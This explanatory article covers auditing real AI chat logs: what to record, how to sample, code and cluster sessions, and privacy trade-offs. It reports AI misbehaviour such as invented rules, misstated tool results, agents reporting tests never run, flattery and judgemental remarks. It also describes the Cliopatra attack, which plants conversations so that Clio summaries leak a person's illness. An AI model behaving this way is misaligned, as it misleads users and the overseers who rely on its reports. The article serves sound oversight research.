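# Auditing production conversation logs as evidence of AI safety

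## What a log audit is and which failures it looks for

A log audit is a systematic reading of completed conversations between real users and a released AI system to find and record where the system failed. People do some of the reading, but language models following written instructions do most of it because there are so many conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Researchers outside the companies have fewer conversations to work with. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) starts from 202,590 ChatGPT conversations that 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan exported and donated.

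### What the log contains

Logs are divided into sessions. A session is one complete conversation between a user and the system, and each message from the user or the assistant is a turn. In the exports that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, every message carries the sender's role (user, assistant or tool), the text and some metadata. Tool messages are easy to overlook, but an audit's conclusion often depends on them. When an assistant looks something up, it receives the retrieved text out of the user's view, and if the log omits that text, nobody can later check whether the assistant reported it faithfully.

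*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) requires the record to contain at least enough information to decide whether a failure occurred. For a customer-service agent, that could mean the transcript and the log of its tool use. Existing records often lack the necessary information. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment that ran stored agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the checker could not apply rules about the order of events.

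A prefix is everything in a session up to and including a chosen user message. The assistant had this in front of it when it began its next reply, so the prefix, along with anything the assistant then looked up, is the fair basis for judging that reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) base their method on prefixes in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They pick user messages at random from recent production traffic (the conversations real users have with a released system), cut each conversation off after the chosen message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply.

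A grader usually does the labelling. It is a language model with a written instruction to label turns or sessions for one kind of failure. Graders differ in how much of a conversation they are given and what they label. Williams and colleagues' graders label only the final assistant turn. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's grader scores one assistant message at a time, with the last five exchanges as context. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 rate whole conversations on a scale from none to severe. These choices matter because a grader cannot flag a contradiction with a message it was not given.

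### How an audit differs from other checks

The usual alternative is a fixed test suite, a set of prompts and pass criteria that someone writes or selects before the run and reuses unchanged. The prompts can be real user messages, as in OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which consists of messages that made earlier models misbehave. Giving each new model the same prompts allows a clean comparison between models. Logs don't allow this because users ask different things from month to month.

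One reason to read logs is that people can only write tests for failures they have already imagined. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) give this reason in *Clio* for building Anthropic's tool for grouping and summarising conversations, writing that benchmarks and red-teaming "can only test for issues we think to look for". OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that each new kind of misbehaviour needs a new evaluation, and that somebody must first know which harm to measure. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can foresee every failure of a system that runs long sessions and calls tools. Any advantage logs have over tests depends on reading them with an open question, because an auditor who only works down a checklist is also limited to failures someone has already imagined. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) looked back at 15 incidents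 in one production agent system and found that its audit, as it stood before each incident, would have fully prevented none of them. In 12 cases, the cause lay in a dimension that nobody had thought to include in the audit.

In red teaming, unlike in a log audit, people deliberately try to make the system fail. A success proves that the failure is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users run into it, because the red teamer chose the input. Red teaming can find rare failures that a log audit may miss. OpenAI notes that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a sample of a million, and it still uses red teaming and adversarial tests for such cases.

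In live blocking, a classifier scores the messages so far while the conversation is still going on, and the system may stop a reply before the user sees it. An auditor comes too late to protect that user, but can read the later turns and doesn't have to decide within moments. The results of one can be used to check the other. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score a random sample of Claude conversations from 1 to 5 for concern, then compared the scores with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers, cluster by cluster. The two mostly moved together, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they diverged, the classifiers had often not flagged translations of sexually explicit text, and had flagged résumé advice and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. The comparison treats the model's score as the truth, so it is more reliable for finding disagreements than for deciding which side was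 right.

User satisfaction is the easiest signal to collect, but it is a poor substitute for an audit because people apparently like some of the replies that an auditor would mark as failures. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among conversations with user feedback, those they flagged as moderate or severe had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline.

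*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service deployment at the delivery company Meituan in which different measures ranked the same models differently. Meituan replaced a commercial model, GPT-5.4, with a smaller one of its own, and the study reports three measures separately: the pass rate on a frozen simulation test, the rate of bad cases that language-model reviewers confirmed by inspecting transcripts, and the satisfaction of live users. After five rounds of retraining, the new model had a bad-case rate of 1.97%, against 4.60% for GPT-5.4, but it still trailed GPT-5.4 on the simulation test and was roughly level with it in user satisfaction. An earlier version of the new model completed many more simulated cases than the untrained base model, yet inspection confirmed more failures in it. The inspected transcripts came from the simulation runs, so the disagreement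 between the pass rate and the bad-case rate comes from reading the conversation instead of checking its outcome, and not from a difference in users.

### Three kinds of failure

A grounding failure is a claim by the assistant that the evidence available to it at that turn does not support, whether or not the claim is true. If an assistant states a rule that its sources do not contain, the claim is a grounding failure even if the rule exists, because the assistant had no basis for it. If it faithfully repeats an error from an official page, the user is misinformed but the claim is grounded, and the page needs correcting. *AskALCF* (2026), which reviews 2,174 production turns of a support assistant for users of high-performance computers, makes a similar distinction. It assesses the quality of the answer separately from whether the search supplied enough material. It then separates gaps in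 the documentation from failures of the search to find existing material, since each problem goes to a different person.

The second failure is harmful evaluative language, which has no standard definition. Medical researchers have studied judgemental wording in patients' notes for years without agreeing on a vocabulary. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language Lexicons* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four published word lists. Together the lists held 321 terms, of which 45 appeared in at least two lists and only three ("unwilling", "noncompliant" and "nonadherent") in all four. Whether a word such as "insist" expresses disapproval depends on the sentence, so it can't be determined from a word list alone.

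Categories of failure apply across more settings than specific words do. A prompt in *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), written for cleaning up medical notes, targets three categories: blame for the patient's condition, doubt about the patient's credibility, and descriptions that malign the patient's character. These cover many failures, but only hostile ones directed at the person the notes discuss. Sharma and colleagues found assistants calling users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side's account. They also found assistants confirming users' beliefs that they were prophets or chosen ones, a form of flattery that any test for stigma would miss.

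A workable definition therefore has to be wider. Evaluative language is wording that judges a person's worth, character, ability or conduct, whether by blame or praise. It is harmful when the judgement goes beyond what the user's question requires and could plausibly hurt someone or mislead the user about herself or another person. Careful readers will sometimes disagree about what counts as harmful, but the definition of evaluative language at least gives them a shared basis for choosing which sentences to assess.

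Intent drift is a change over several turns in what the user is trying to do, or in what the assistant takes the user to want. Other papers use "drift" differently. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) applies the term only to the user. A simulated user revises her request mid-conversation, and the paper measures how much less often the agent fulfils the final request than when the request is stable from the start. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) applies the term to the assistant, and counts any turn that departs from the goal or protocol of the session. That definition includes badly grounded answers, so using it would merge two failures with different causes. The study's drift labels were also less reliable than its other measures, and it treated its drift results as exploratory.

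Users can reasonably change their aim during a conversation, since people work out what they want by asking. The assistant fails when it handles the change badly, for instance when it keeps answering a question the user has dropped, or helps in small steps with something it would have declined if asked outright. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), which examined sessions from a production agent platform, kept only those with at least two human messages, since a change can only be detected by comparison with an earlier message. Even a long transcript doesn't record the user's motives, and Tamkin and colleagues list the inability to determine a user's intentions definitively among the fundamental limits of their tool.

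### An invented session

The following session, the housing benefit office and its rules are invented. A woman writes to an assistant on the office's website.

In her first message she gives her rent and income and asks whether she qualifies. The assistant retrieves the office's eligibility page, which lists limits on income and savings but no deadline. It replies that on these figures she probably qualifies, and adds, "You must apply within 30 days of moving in." In her second message she says she moved in seven weeks ago and asks what happens if she has missed the deadline. The assistant tells her that a late claim needs a written explanation and that she may lose the money for the weeks before it arrives.

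In her third message, she says that her partner stays with her for part of the week and asks whether that matters. The assistant answers that the office may count him as a member of the household and that she should mention him on the form. It adds, "People who leave this out are dishonest." In her fourth message, she asks how the office defines living together, and the assistant summarises the definition in the office's published guidance. In her fifth, she asks which records the office checks, and the assistant lists the kinds named in the office's privacy notice. In her sixth, she asks how to word the form so that her partner is not counted. The example stops before the assistant's reply because what would make a good reply depends on how one reads the first five exchanges.

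The conversation has eleven messages, six from the user and five from the assistant. A reviewer who received them shuffled, one at a time, would probably pass nine. The first answer is clear and specific, and its last sentence looks like helpful detail from a good adviser. Only someone with the retrieved page open would notice that the deadline isn't on it. The second answer is prudent advice about late claims to anyone who accepts the deadline. Any careful claimant might ask the fourth and fifth questions, and the answers match their sources. The two messages that would probably not pass are the remark about dishonest people, which stands out even without context, and the sixth question, which would at least make a reader pause.

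Roy Chowdhury and Garimella measured a similar problem in health conversations. They scored the same ChatGPT replies twice, first without the user's history and then with a profile drawn from the user's earlier conversations. About one in four conversations that had looked safe without the history were rated unsafe for that user once the profile was included. The ratings came from a language model rather than a clinician, so the figure describes risk, not injury. The missing context was in other sessions, whereas in the housing example it is a few lines earlier in the same conversation.

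The second question matters for another reason. The user asks about a missed deadline only because the assistant has just invented one, and a test with prewritten user messages would be unlikely to include that question. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) scripted every user message in advance. It acknowledges that a scripted user cannot react to what the model says, and it reports screening 750 user turns for places where the exchange stopped making sense. In a log the user does react, so an early error can shape everything she asks afterwards.

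The sixth message has at least two honest readings and one dishonest one. Her partner may keep his own flat and fall outside the office's definition, in which case she wants to state this so that a clerk does not misread it. She may have misunderstood the definition. Or he may have moved in, and she wants help hiding it. The fourth and fifth questions fit all three readings.

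## Collecting the sessions: what to record and who is left out

Auditors can check that the assistant invented the deadline in the housing session only if someone saved the retrieved page as the assistant received it, before anyone knew it would matter. A link is not enough, because the office may have added a deadline to the page since the session, or the search tool may have passed on only an extract. Other parts of the record are just as easy to lose.

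### What the record needs

| What to keep | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Every message, in order | Did the assistant contradict something it or the user had said earlier? |
| The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) | Did the model break an instruction, or follow a bad one? |
| The model version | Which release failed, and did a later one fix it? |
| Retrieved passages as the model saw them | Did the evidence support the claim at that turn? |
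| Tool calls and their results, errors included | Did the assistant do what it told the user it had done? |
| A note of any truncation | Did the assistant ignore an early message, or had the software already cut it? |
| Timestamps | Which rules applied that day, and what happened first? |

Even the message history can need reconstruction. WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models, began as 2,713,695 separate exchanges on a server. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe joining these into 1,054,528 conversations by matching the earlier text, the IP address and the browser details. They sometimes had to loosen the address rule because users' addresses changed mid-conversation. If exchanges are joined wrongly, an auditor could see a contradiction that no user saw. Issuing a session number at the start of each conversation would prevent this.

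Model versions and timestamps help an auditor trace a change in behaviour to its cause. In WildChat, the share of toxic replies fell sharply after June 2023, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to OpenAI's model update on 27 June. System prompts help for the same reason. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more during one ChatGPT model's life than between successive models. But OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during that time, so an auditor can't use the comparison to separate the effects of those changes from the effects of changes in what users asked.

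Williams and colleagues track failures including lying about tools, in which the model misstates a tool's output or invents one. With coding agents, even saved tool results may not be enough to detect this, because a command's output depends on the state of the files when it ran. For a separate test on coding sessions, the team sampled only from traffic for which it had the full state of the code.

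### Where the sessions come from

An auditor can get sessions from the company that runs the system, from users who donate them, or from a public collection. These sources differ in what users agreed to. Companies usually rely on a privacy policy and an account setting, while donors choose what to share. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) gave 26 students a browser extension for submitting ChatGPT conversations one by one, and the students could later delete any they had submitted.

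Public collections differ in how users agreed to be included. For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues put two free chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and one on GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and demonstrations. Users needed no account, but they had to accept an agreement on collection, use and sharing, then confirm in a second window that the team could publish their data. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) holds a million conversations with 25 models from a free website where people try out and compare chatbots. Its users consented through the site's terms of use. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations from links that users of five chatbots had made public. Publishing a link is a weaker sign of agreement to research than the consent given for either of the other two collections.

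Operators have the most recent data. The newest sample in Williams and colleagues' study dates from March 2026, whereas LMSYS-Chat-1M covers April to August 2023 and the original WildChat runs from April 2023 to May 2024. A larger WildChat release continues to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in its daily traffic and used only the conversations from before September 2024. An auditor can have a newer model answer the old questions, which OpenAI found gives a rough guide to current failure rates, but this doesn't update the questions themselves. The old conversations are also short, which leaves little in which to look for intent drift. In the WildChat sample used in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), about 67% of conversations had two user turns or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

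None of the three routes gives a cross-section of users. WildChat's chatbots attracted people from the IT world and from the Reddit forums where the link circulated, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity drew more toxic content. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of WildChat's user turns, compared with 3.08% in a sample of 1,000 LMSYS conversations. The GPT-4 chatbot also had no traffic from July to October 2023 because the collectors had suspended it for budgetary reasons.

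LMSYS users were mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out new models, and some prompts look as if a script sent them in batches. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, with adversarial and explicit prompts concentrated near the start. A failure rate from this collection is therefore better evidence of how models perform under testing than of how they perform in ordinary use.

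Ojewale and colleagues let the students choose which conversations to donate. They asked for ones worth reflecting on and told the students to leave out sensitive ones, so the sample cannot show how the assistant handles a private crisis. The students also reported what they had wanted and whether they got it, which a transcript alone doesn't record. They failed to reach their goal in 23.1% of conversations, although average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5. Exports of whole accounts, which Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used, give donors less choice over what to include, though people still choose whether to donate.

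Researchers narrow the data further. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) kept only WildChat's English conversations, dropped those that ended in an immediate refusal or carried an adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable tag, and sampled 100,000 of the rest. These filters suit a study of everyday work, but an auditor who reused the sample would find few harmless requests that the model wrongly refused at the outset and few successful attempts to break its safeguards.

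Comparing two collections does not remove these biases. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) compares ShareChat with WildChat and warns that any difference between them mixes the effect of how conversations entered each collection with the effects of geography, model versions and how much of each reply was preserved.

Hidden reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers, is normally available in full only to the operator. ShareChat preserves the thinking traces that some chatbots display, but outsiders generally cannot get the raw version. Some failures are hard to define without the reasoning. For example, Williams and colleagues' category "fabricated facts" covers information that the model presents as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not. To test how much the missing reasoning matters, they had recent models answer WildChat conversations and then estimated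 real failure rates with and without it. For the misalignment categories, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.5 on average with the reasoning and 3.1 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect varied by category, however. In a version of the analysis with more models, Sheahan and Carroll found that removing the reasoning roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, where the model presents a doubtful answer as certain.

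### What one operator's study left out

Operators have the most data, but they don't audit all of it. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 700,000 from the GPT-5.4 release and about 200,000 from each of three earlier releases. They included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API that other companies use to build products on the models, and the coding agent Codex. They also excluded every conversation with a file attached, because their software could not process them. They say their rates best represent this filtered traffic. Readers can only infer what the excluded traffic contains from who uses each product and why.

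Many people who opt out probably discuss clients, patients or their own legal trouble, so the sample may miss careless advice on confidential matters. This is a bigger concern with Temporary Chats, which users choose when they would rather not leave a conversation in their history. Someone might use one to ask a question like the claimant's sixth message, about wording a form so that her partner is not counted. If talk of self-harm, sex or petty fraud is more common in these chats, the measured failure rates for those subjects could be too low.

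Excluding API traffic removes whole products from a study. The hypothetical housing office would probably have built its assistant on an API, so none of its sessions could appear. The study would also miss failures caused by an operator's badly written system prompt or outdated documents. Leaving out enterprise accounts could hide a related problem, such as an assistant inventing a clause in a company's leave policy that staff then act on.

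Leaving out Codex hides failures in what an agent does, such as deleting the wrong files or reporting a test it never ran. Williams and colleagues examined about 120,000 Codex sessions separately, but these came from OpenAI's own staff, who are not typical customers. Attachments matter for grounding because people upload documents such as a lease or a laboratory report and ask what they mean. A misreading would be among the easiest failures to prove because the evidence is in the session.

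The exclusion of employees is the easiest to defend, because staff may deliberately test the product, which would distort a picture of ordinary use. However, the study may then miss faults in features that staff try first. The sampling dates also limit which failures the study can find. The GPT-5.4 sample covers the second and third weeks after release, which is too early to catch failures that appear only once people have come to rely on a new feature.

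Other large studies have similar gaps. Tamkin and colleagues left business and API customers out of their published results from Anthropic's Clio tool. Anthropic runs Clio on part of its API traffic for safety investigations but keeps those results internal. OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT omits business and education accounts, under-18s and people who were not logged in, according to a summary by the United Nations University. The studies share some of these gaps, so pooling their results would not fill them.

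### Privacy and the life of a log

Many of these exclusions protect somebody. But NIST, the US standards agency, calls monitoring after deployment crucial because AI systems are variable and behave unpredictably. Its report on the subject, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues), followed three workshops with practitioners in 2025. Harm can also surface late. The housing claimant may learn only months later that there was never a deadline, and if the operator has deleted the session by then, nobody can establish what the assistant told her.

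A privacy advocate would reply that the user typed those messages to get help with her rent, and that a setting about model improvement is weak consent to having strangers read them. Her partner, whose living arrangements are now recorded in the logs, never consented at all. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, tends to support the advocate's position. It requires organisations to collect no more personal data than their purpose needs and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary, though it allows longer storage for research, with safeguards.

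De-identification is the usual compromise, but it can damage the evidence. Zhao and colleagues used software to strip names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web links from WildChat. Without the links, an auditor cannot check whether a cited page supports the claim. Zheng and colleagues tried to remove whole conversations that contained identifying details. This keeps the remaining text intact but excludes the people who explained their circumstances most fully.

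Cleaning the data does not settle the privacy question either. WildChat includes a scrambled form of each user's IP address along with their country and state, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could use such data to link one person's conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* tried this with about 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million scrambled addresses, and treated the results for individual users with caution. An auditor needs such links to count how many people encountered a failure, but they also create a risk, because several conversations together may identify someone even if no single conversation would.

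Operators can also limit who reads the conversations. In Clio's ordinary use, a model reads them, and analysts see only summaries of groups that contain enough separate accounts. Tamkin and colleagues treat even details that would identify a 15-person business as private. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops some of these protections and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to accounts and read flagged conversations. The team also worries about reviewers, because the work is repetitive and sometimes distressing. However, analysts who read only summaries can miss a single grave failure, a limitation Tamkin and colleagues concede for rare events. An audit also needs some people who can read the conversations themselves, to check whether the grader labelled them correctly.

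The two sides conflict most directly over retention. WildChat's agreement lets the collectors keep data "for as long as necessary", which sets no real limit, and nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded. MonitrLLM gave its donors more control and lost some evidence as a result. Only 194 of the 206 submitted reports remained usable, because some share links no longer worked when the researchers needed the transcripts.

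The operator can resolve part of the conflict by setting different time limits for different parts of the record. System prompts, model versions and public web pages usually contain nothing about the user, so the operator can keep them for years. The messages need a short, stated limit. If the operator kept only the labels after that, the counts would remain, but nobody could regrade the sessions after finding a fault in the grader. A reasonable exception would cover the sessions behind each published finding and a random sample of the sessions the grader passed, since any problems it missed would be among those. The operator would keep these sessions under restricted access until the deadline for disputing the finding had passed. Because their messages would be kept longer than other users', the operator should tell the users affected, let them withdraw, and publish how many did.

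## Finding failures that nobody listed in advance

No team can read a million conversations, so it has to choose which of the operator's usable stored sessions to read. How it picks that sample determines which failures it can find.

### Which sessions to read

In a uniform random sample, every session has the same chance of selection. The auditor needs no prior idea of where failures occur, so the sample can contain kinds of failure that nobody has imagined. Finding failures this way is slow, because most of the sampled sessions will usually be sound.

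Auditors find more failures per hour when they read sessions that a classifier has flagged, but mainly the kinds of failure the classifier was built to detect. Suppose the housing office runs a classifier for threats of violence, and its auditors read only what it flags. The session with the invented deadline contains no threat, so unless the classifier misfires, the auditors won't see it, however many flagged sessions they read. They might happen to notice an invented deadline in an angry claimant's session, but they wouldn't learn that invented deadlines also occur in polite ones.

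Because Tamkin and colleagues started their comparison from a random sample, they could find conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had missed. The classifiers flagged 31% of one group of similar conversations, in which users wanted unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Someone reading only flagged sessions would have missed the other 69%, though some of those may have been harmless. Flagged sessions are the right sample for finding false alarms.

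Complaints lead an auditor to failures that mattered to somebody, including some that look harmless in a transcript. But users can only complain about what they notice. The housing claimant believes the deadline, so they have no reason to object to it.

Long sessions deserve extra attention because people often keep typing when something has gone wrong. Ojewale and colleagues collected conversations from students, who reported that 30.0% of conversations with a follow-up message failed, compared with 12.0% of single exchanges. Failed conversations averaged 6.11 user messages, and successful ones averaged 3.12. These figures come from only 25 students. Sampling long sessions will also tend to miss errors that users believed immediately, ending the conversation without noticing them.

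An auditor can also have software group similar sessions into clusters and then read a few from each. This covers uncommon subjects that a random sample would rarely include, and it can reveal patterns visible only across many accounts. The results depend on what the software compares. If it groups sessions by subject, a session with a correct deadline ends up in the same cluster as one with an invented deadline.

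An auditor can combine several of these samples, as long as they record how they drew each session. Failures are probably more common among complaints and long sessions than in traffic as a whole, so the auditor has to correct for the selection before estimating the overall failure rate.

### Open reading

Reading without a checklist still follows a procedure:

1. Read each session from beginning to end.
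2. Write a short note, in ordinary words, on the first thing that went wrong.
3. After a few dozen sessions, sort the notes into groups that seem to describe the same fault.
4. Turn the groups into a codebook, the written list of failure labels, each with a definition and examples that do and do not fit.
5. Reread the earlier sessions with the codebook, then read new ones, and revise it until new sessions add no new label.

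The developer guide *How do I debug multi-turn conversation traces?* (hamel.dev, 2025) recommends starting with a single judgement of whether the conversation met the user's goal. It advises first reading the messages the user saw, then opening the tool calls only if something seems wrong. This saves time, but a reader who worked this way would probably miss the housing assistant's invented deadline. An auditor checking grounding therefore needs the retrieved page open from the start.

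hamel.dev also advises noting only the first failure to begin with, because later ones often follow from it. The claimant's second question and the advice she gets about late claims both depend on the invented deadline. An auditor who recorded the two answers as separate faults might ask someone to rewrite the guidance on late claims, when removing the deadline would have prevented both.

The remark about dishonest people is unrelated to the deadline and needs its own note. A reader who always stopped at the first failure would miss it, along with other faults that tend to come late in a session, such as mishandling a change in what the user wants. The guide postpones noting independent failures until the reader has more experience. In an audit, the second reading is a good time to add them.

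It can also be unclear whether the earlier turns contributed to a failure. The guide describes a shopping assistant that states the wrong return policy in its fourth turn. To check, the developer asks about the return window as the only message in a new conversation. If the answer is still wrong, the length of the conversation was not the cause, and the fault probably lies in the search or in what the model knows.

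For the housing office, one codebook entry might be "unsupported rule", defined as a requirement, deadline or amount that is missing from the text the assistant retrieved. The entry would give the 30-day deadline as an example and, as a counterexample, a wrong deadline that the assistant copied from an outdated page. Without the counterexample, two readers who accept the definition could still label that case differently.

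A run of sessions that adds no new label does not show that every failure has been found. A failure that occurs in one session in a hundred has a better than one-in-three chance of being absent from a hundred random sessions. An auditor who has read a random sample of that size has probably found the common failures but may have found few of the rare ones. If every session came from flagged traffic, new labels could soon stop appearing while most failures outside that traffic remained undiscovered.

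### Asking users what went wrong

Ojewale and colleagues developed their codebook through close reading too, but they also had the notes and ratings that the students submitted through MonitrLLM. Two researchers independently labelled all 194 usable conversations, reading the student's purpose and outcome note before the transcript. For ambiguous cases, they wrote a sentence identifying the evidence for the label, and they settled disagreements by discussing that evidence.

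A conversation counted as a failure only if the note or the rating showed that the student had not reached the goal. By this standard, 45 conversations failed.

| What went wrong | Mean rating (1–5) | Cases | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of the request | 2.80 | 15 | 33.3% |
| Dissatisfaction, cause unclear | 3.18 | 11 | 24.4% |
| Repeated attempts without a usable result | 2.60 | 10 | 22.2% |
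| False or invented facts | 3.57 | 7 | 15.6% |
| Model refused or could not do the task | 4.00 | 1 | 2.2% |
| Inadequate grounding or sources | 4.00 | 1 | 2.2% |

In the largest category, the model answered a different question from the one the student meant. Such an answer can look good to a reader who doesn't know what the student wanted. The students' notes also helped explain why some conversations stopped. One student gave up on a coding problem because it was too much work, which can look the same in a transcript as stopping because she had what she needed. Another student sent 16 follow-up messages and gave a rating of 4 out of 5. Nothing in the transcript pointed to a failure, but the student estimated in a note that about 10% of the answers were inaccurate.

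The coders always read the notes before the transcript, so nobody knows how many of the 45 failures they would have caught from the transcript alone. The study also counted only failures that the student noticed and chose to report. Ojewale and colleagues therefore treat the seven factual errors they found as a lower bound, and think the single case of missing grounding almost certainly understates the real number. This makes user notes good evidence of misunderstood requests but poor evidence of false claims that users believed. In nearly a quarter of the failures, the cause was unclear even from the note and transcript together.

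### Clio: sorting conversations by machine

Open reading by hand can cover hundreds of sessions, perhaps thousands. The usual method for covering millions goes back to Clio, which Anthropic published in December 2024. Tamkin and colleagues point out that similar tools already existed for general text. Clio applied the idea to the private traffic of a large assistant, in five steps:

1. **Facet extraction.** A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Each answer is a "facet". Software calculates simple facets, such as the number of turns, directly.
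2. **Embedding and clustering.** Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then picks a chosen number of centres, assigns every conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. **Description.** A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
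4. **Hierarchy.** Clio gathers thousands of small clusters under a few dozen broad headings.
5. **Exploration.** An analyst browses the clusters on a map or in a tree, and can colour them by another facet, such as the share of conversations in which the assistant refused.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 synthetic chats whose subjects they knew. Clio put 94% of the chats in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The team estimates that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81.

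Clio's clearest successes were patterns that nobody could have seen by reading conversations one at a time. One large cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to produce spam, and banned them. Another cluster exposed accounts that used the same elaborate prompt to obtain sexual role-play. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it caught some wording that a search for matching text would have missed.

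This kind of clustering can miss errors like the invented deadline in the housing session. Clio would probably summarize that session as something like "asks about eligibility for housing benefit" and group it with hundreds of sound conversations on the subject. The deadline would be lost in this first step because the model doing the summarizing is asked about the user's task. To find the error, the auditor would have to ask the model about the assistant's reply and give it the retrieved page.

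Clio's successor, now named Anthropic Insights, lets outside researchers ask questions about the assistant too. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote their own questions for the tool. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The tool clusters the answers to open-ended questions and counts the answers to multiple-choice ones.

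A small mistake in the wording of such questions can produce false reports of failure. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Claude will find a fault in every conversation if the question demands one and offers no way to answer "no issues". The descriptions can then make the fault sound worse, so that ordinary legal guidance becomes "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats becomes "overconfidence". Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading clusters.

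Researchers in the pilot had no access to the conversations, so they could not detect such errors by reading them. They first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading answers on Claude's data.

An auditor also cannot treat the size of a cluster as a failure rate. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and each conversation goes into only one, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Anthropic recommends counting with fixed categories and using clusters to find out what each category contains. It also warns that the accuracy figures in the original Clio paper apply to topics and cannot support claims about the model's behaviour. An auditor can use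 a worrying cluster to decide what to read next, but cannot report the cluster itself as a finding.

### Can the clusters expose a user?

Clio protects users' privacy in four layers. The model that summarises each conversation is told to leave out private details. Clio drops clusters with too few separate accounts or conversations. The model that describes the clusters has the same instruction, and a final model removes any description that still contains private details. Tamkin and colleagues checked an analysis of 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. Safety investigations, such as the one that exposed the spam accounts, skip the minimum cluster sizes and the final check.

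None of these layers has a mathematical guarantee, and *Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack meant to defeat them all. The attacker already knows a few facts about someone, such as age, gender and one symptom, and adds conversations to the traffic to try to make the published summaries reveal that person's illness. The team tested the attack on a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system, using 100 synthetic medical chats mixed with real chats from WildChat.

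With Claude models, the strongest version of the attack identified the correct illness in about 40% of cases, compared with about 20% for an informed guess without Clio's output. With the most vulnerable of the four model families tested, a more cautious version extracted the illness in about two thirds of cases and was almost never wrong. The attack became much weaker as the data grew. When Claude models processed 100,000 chats, it worked on about 2% of targets, with five known symptoms instead of one. The privacy-checking model passed every cluster from which the attack had confidently extracted an illness.

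When the team reported the weakness, Anthropic acknowledged the risk, questioned whether the attack was feasible in practice and listed protections it was exploring. In a fuller account published in August 2026, Anthropic said that planting conversations was possible but far too difficult for the reward, because an outsider would not know the researcher's question or the sampling dates in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected from a very large volume of traffic. Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to examine the clusters from the pilot. They could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

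A revised version of *Cliopatra* replies that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design beforehand, and that malicious users already send AI systems conversations in bulk. The Imperial test doesn't settle this, because the specialists worked from finished clusters and couldn't add conversations. Its result is reassuring about attackers who only read the published data. Protection against attackers who can also add conversations depends largely on the volume of traffic and the secrecy of the study's design, and nobody has published a test of either on the live system.

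Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee. It limits how much any one conversation can affect what an analyst publishes. Take two sets of conversations, x and x′, that differ by a single conversation, and any set of possible results E. A method M satisfies the definition if

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less anyone can learn from the result about whether a particular conversation was present. With ε = 0.04 and δ = 0, adding or removing one conversation can make a result at most about 4% more likely.

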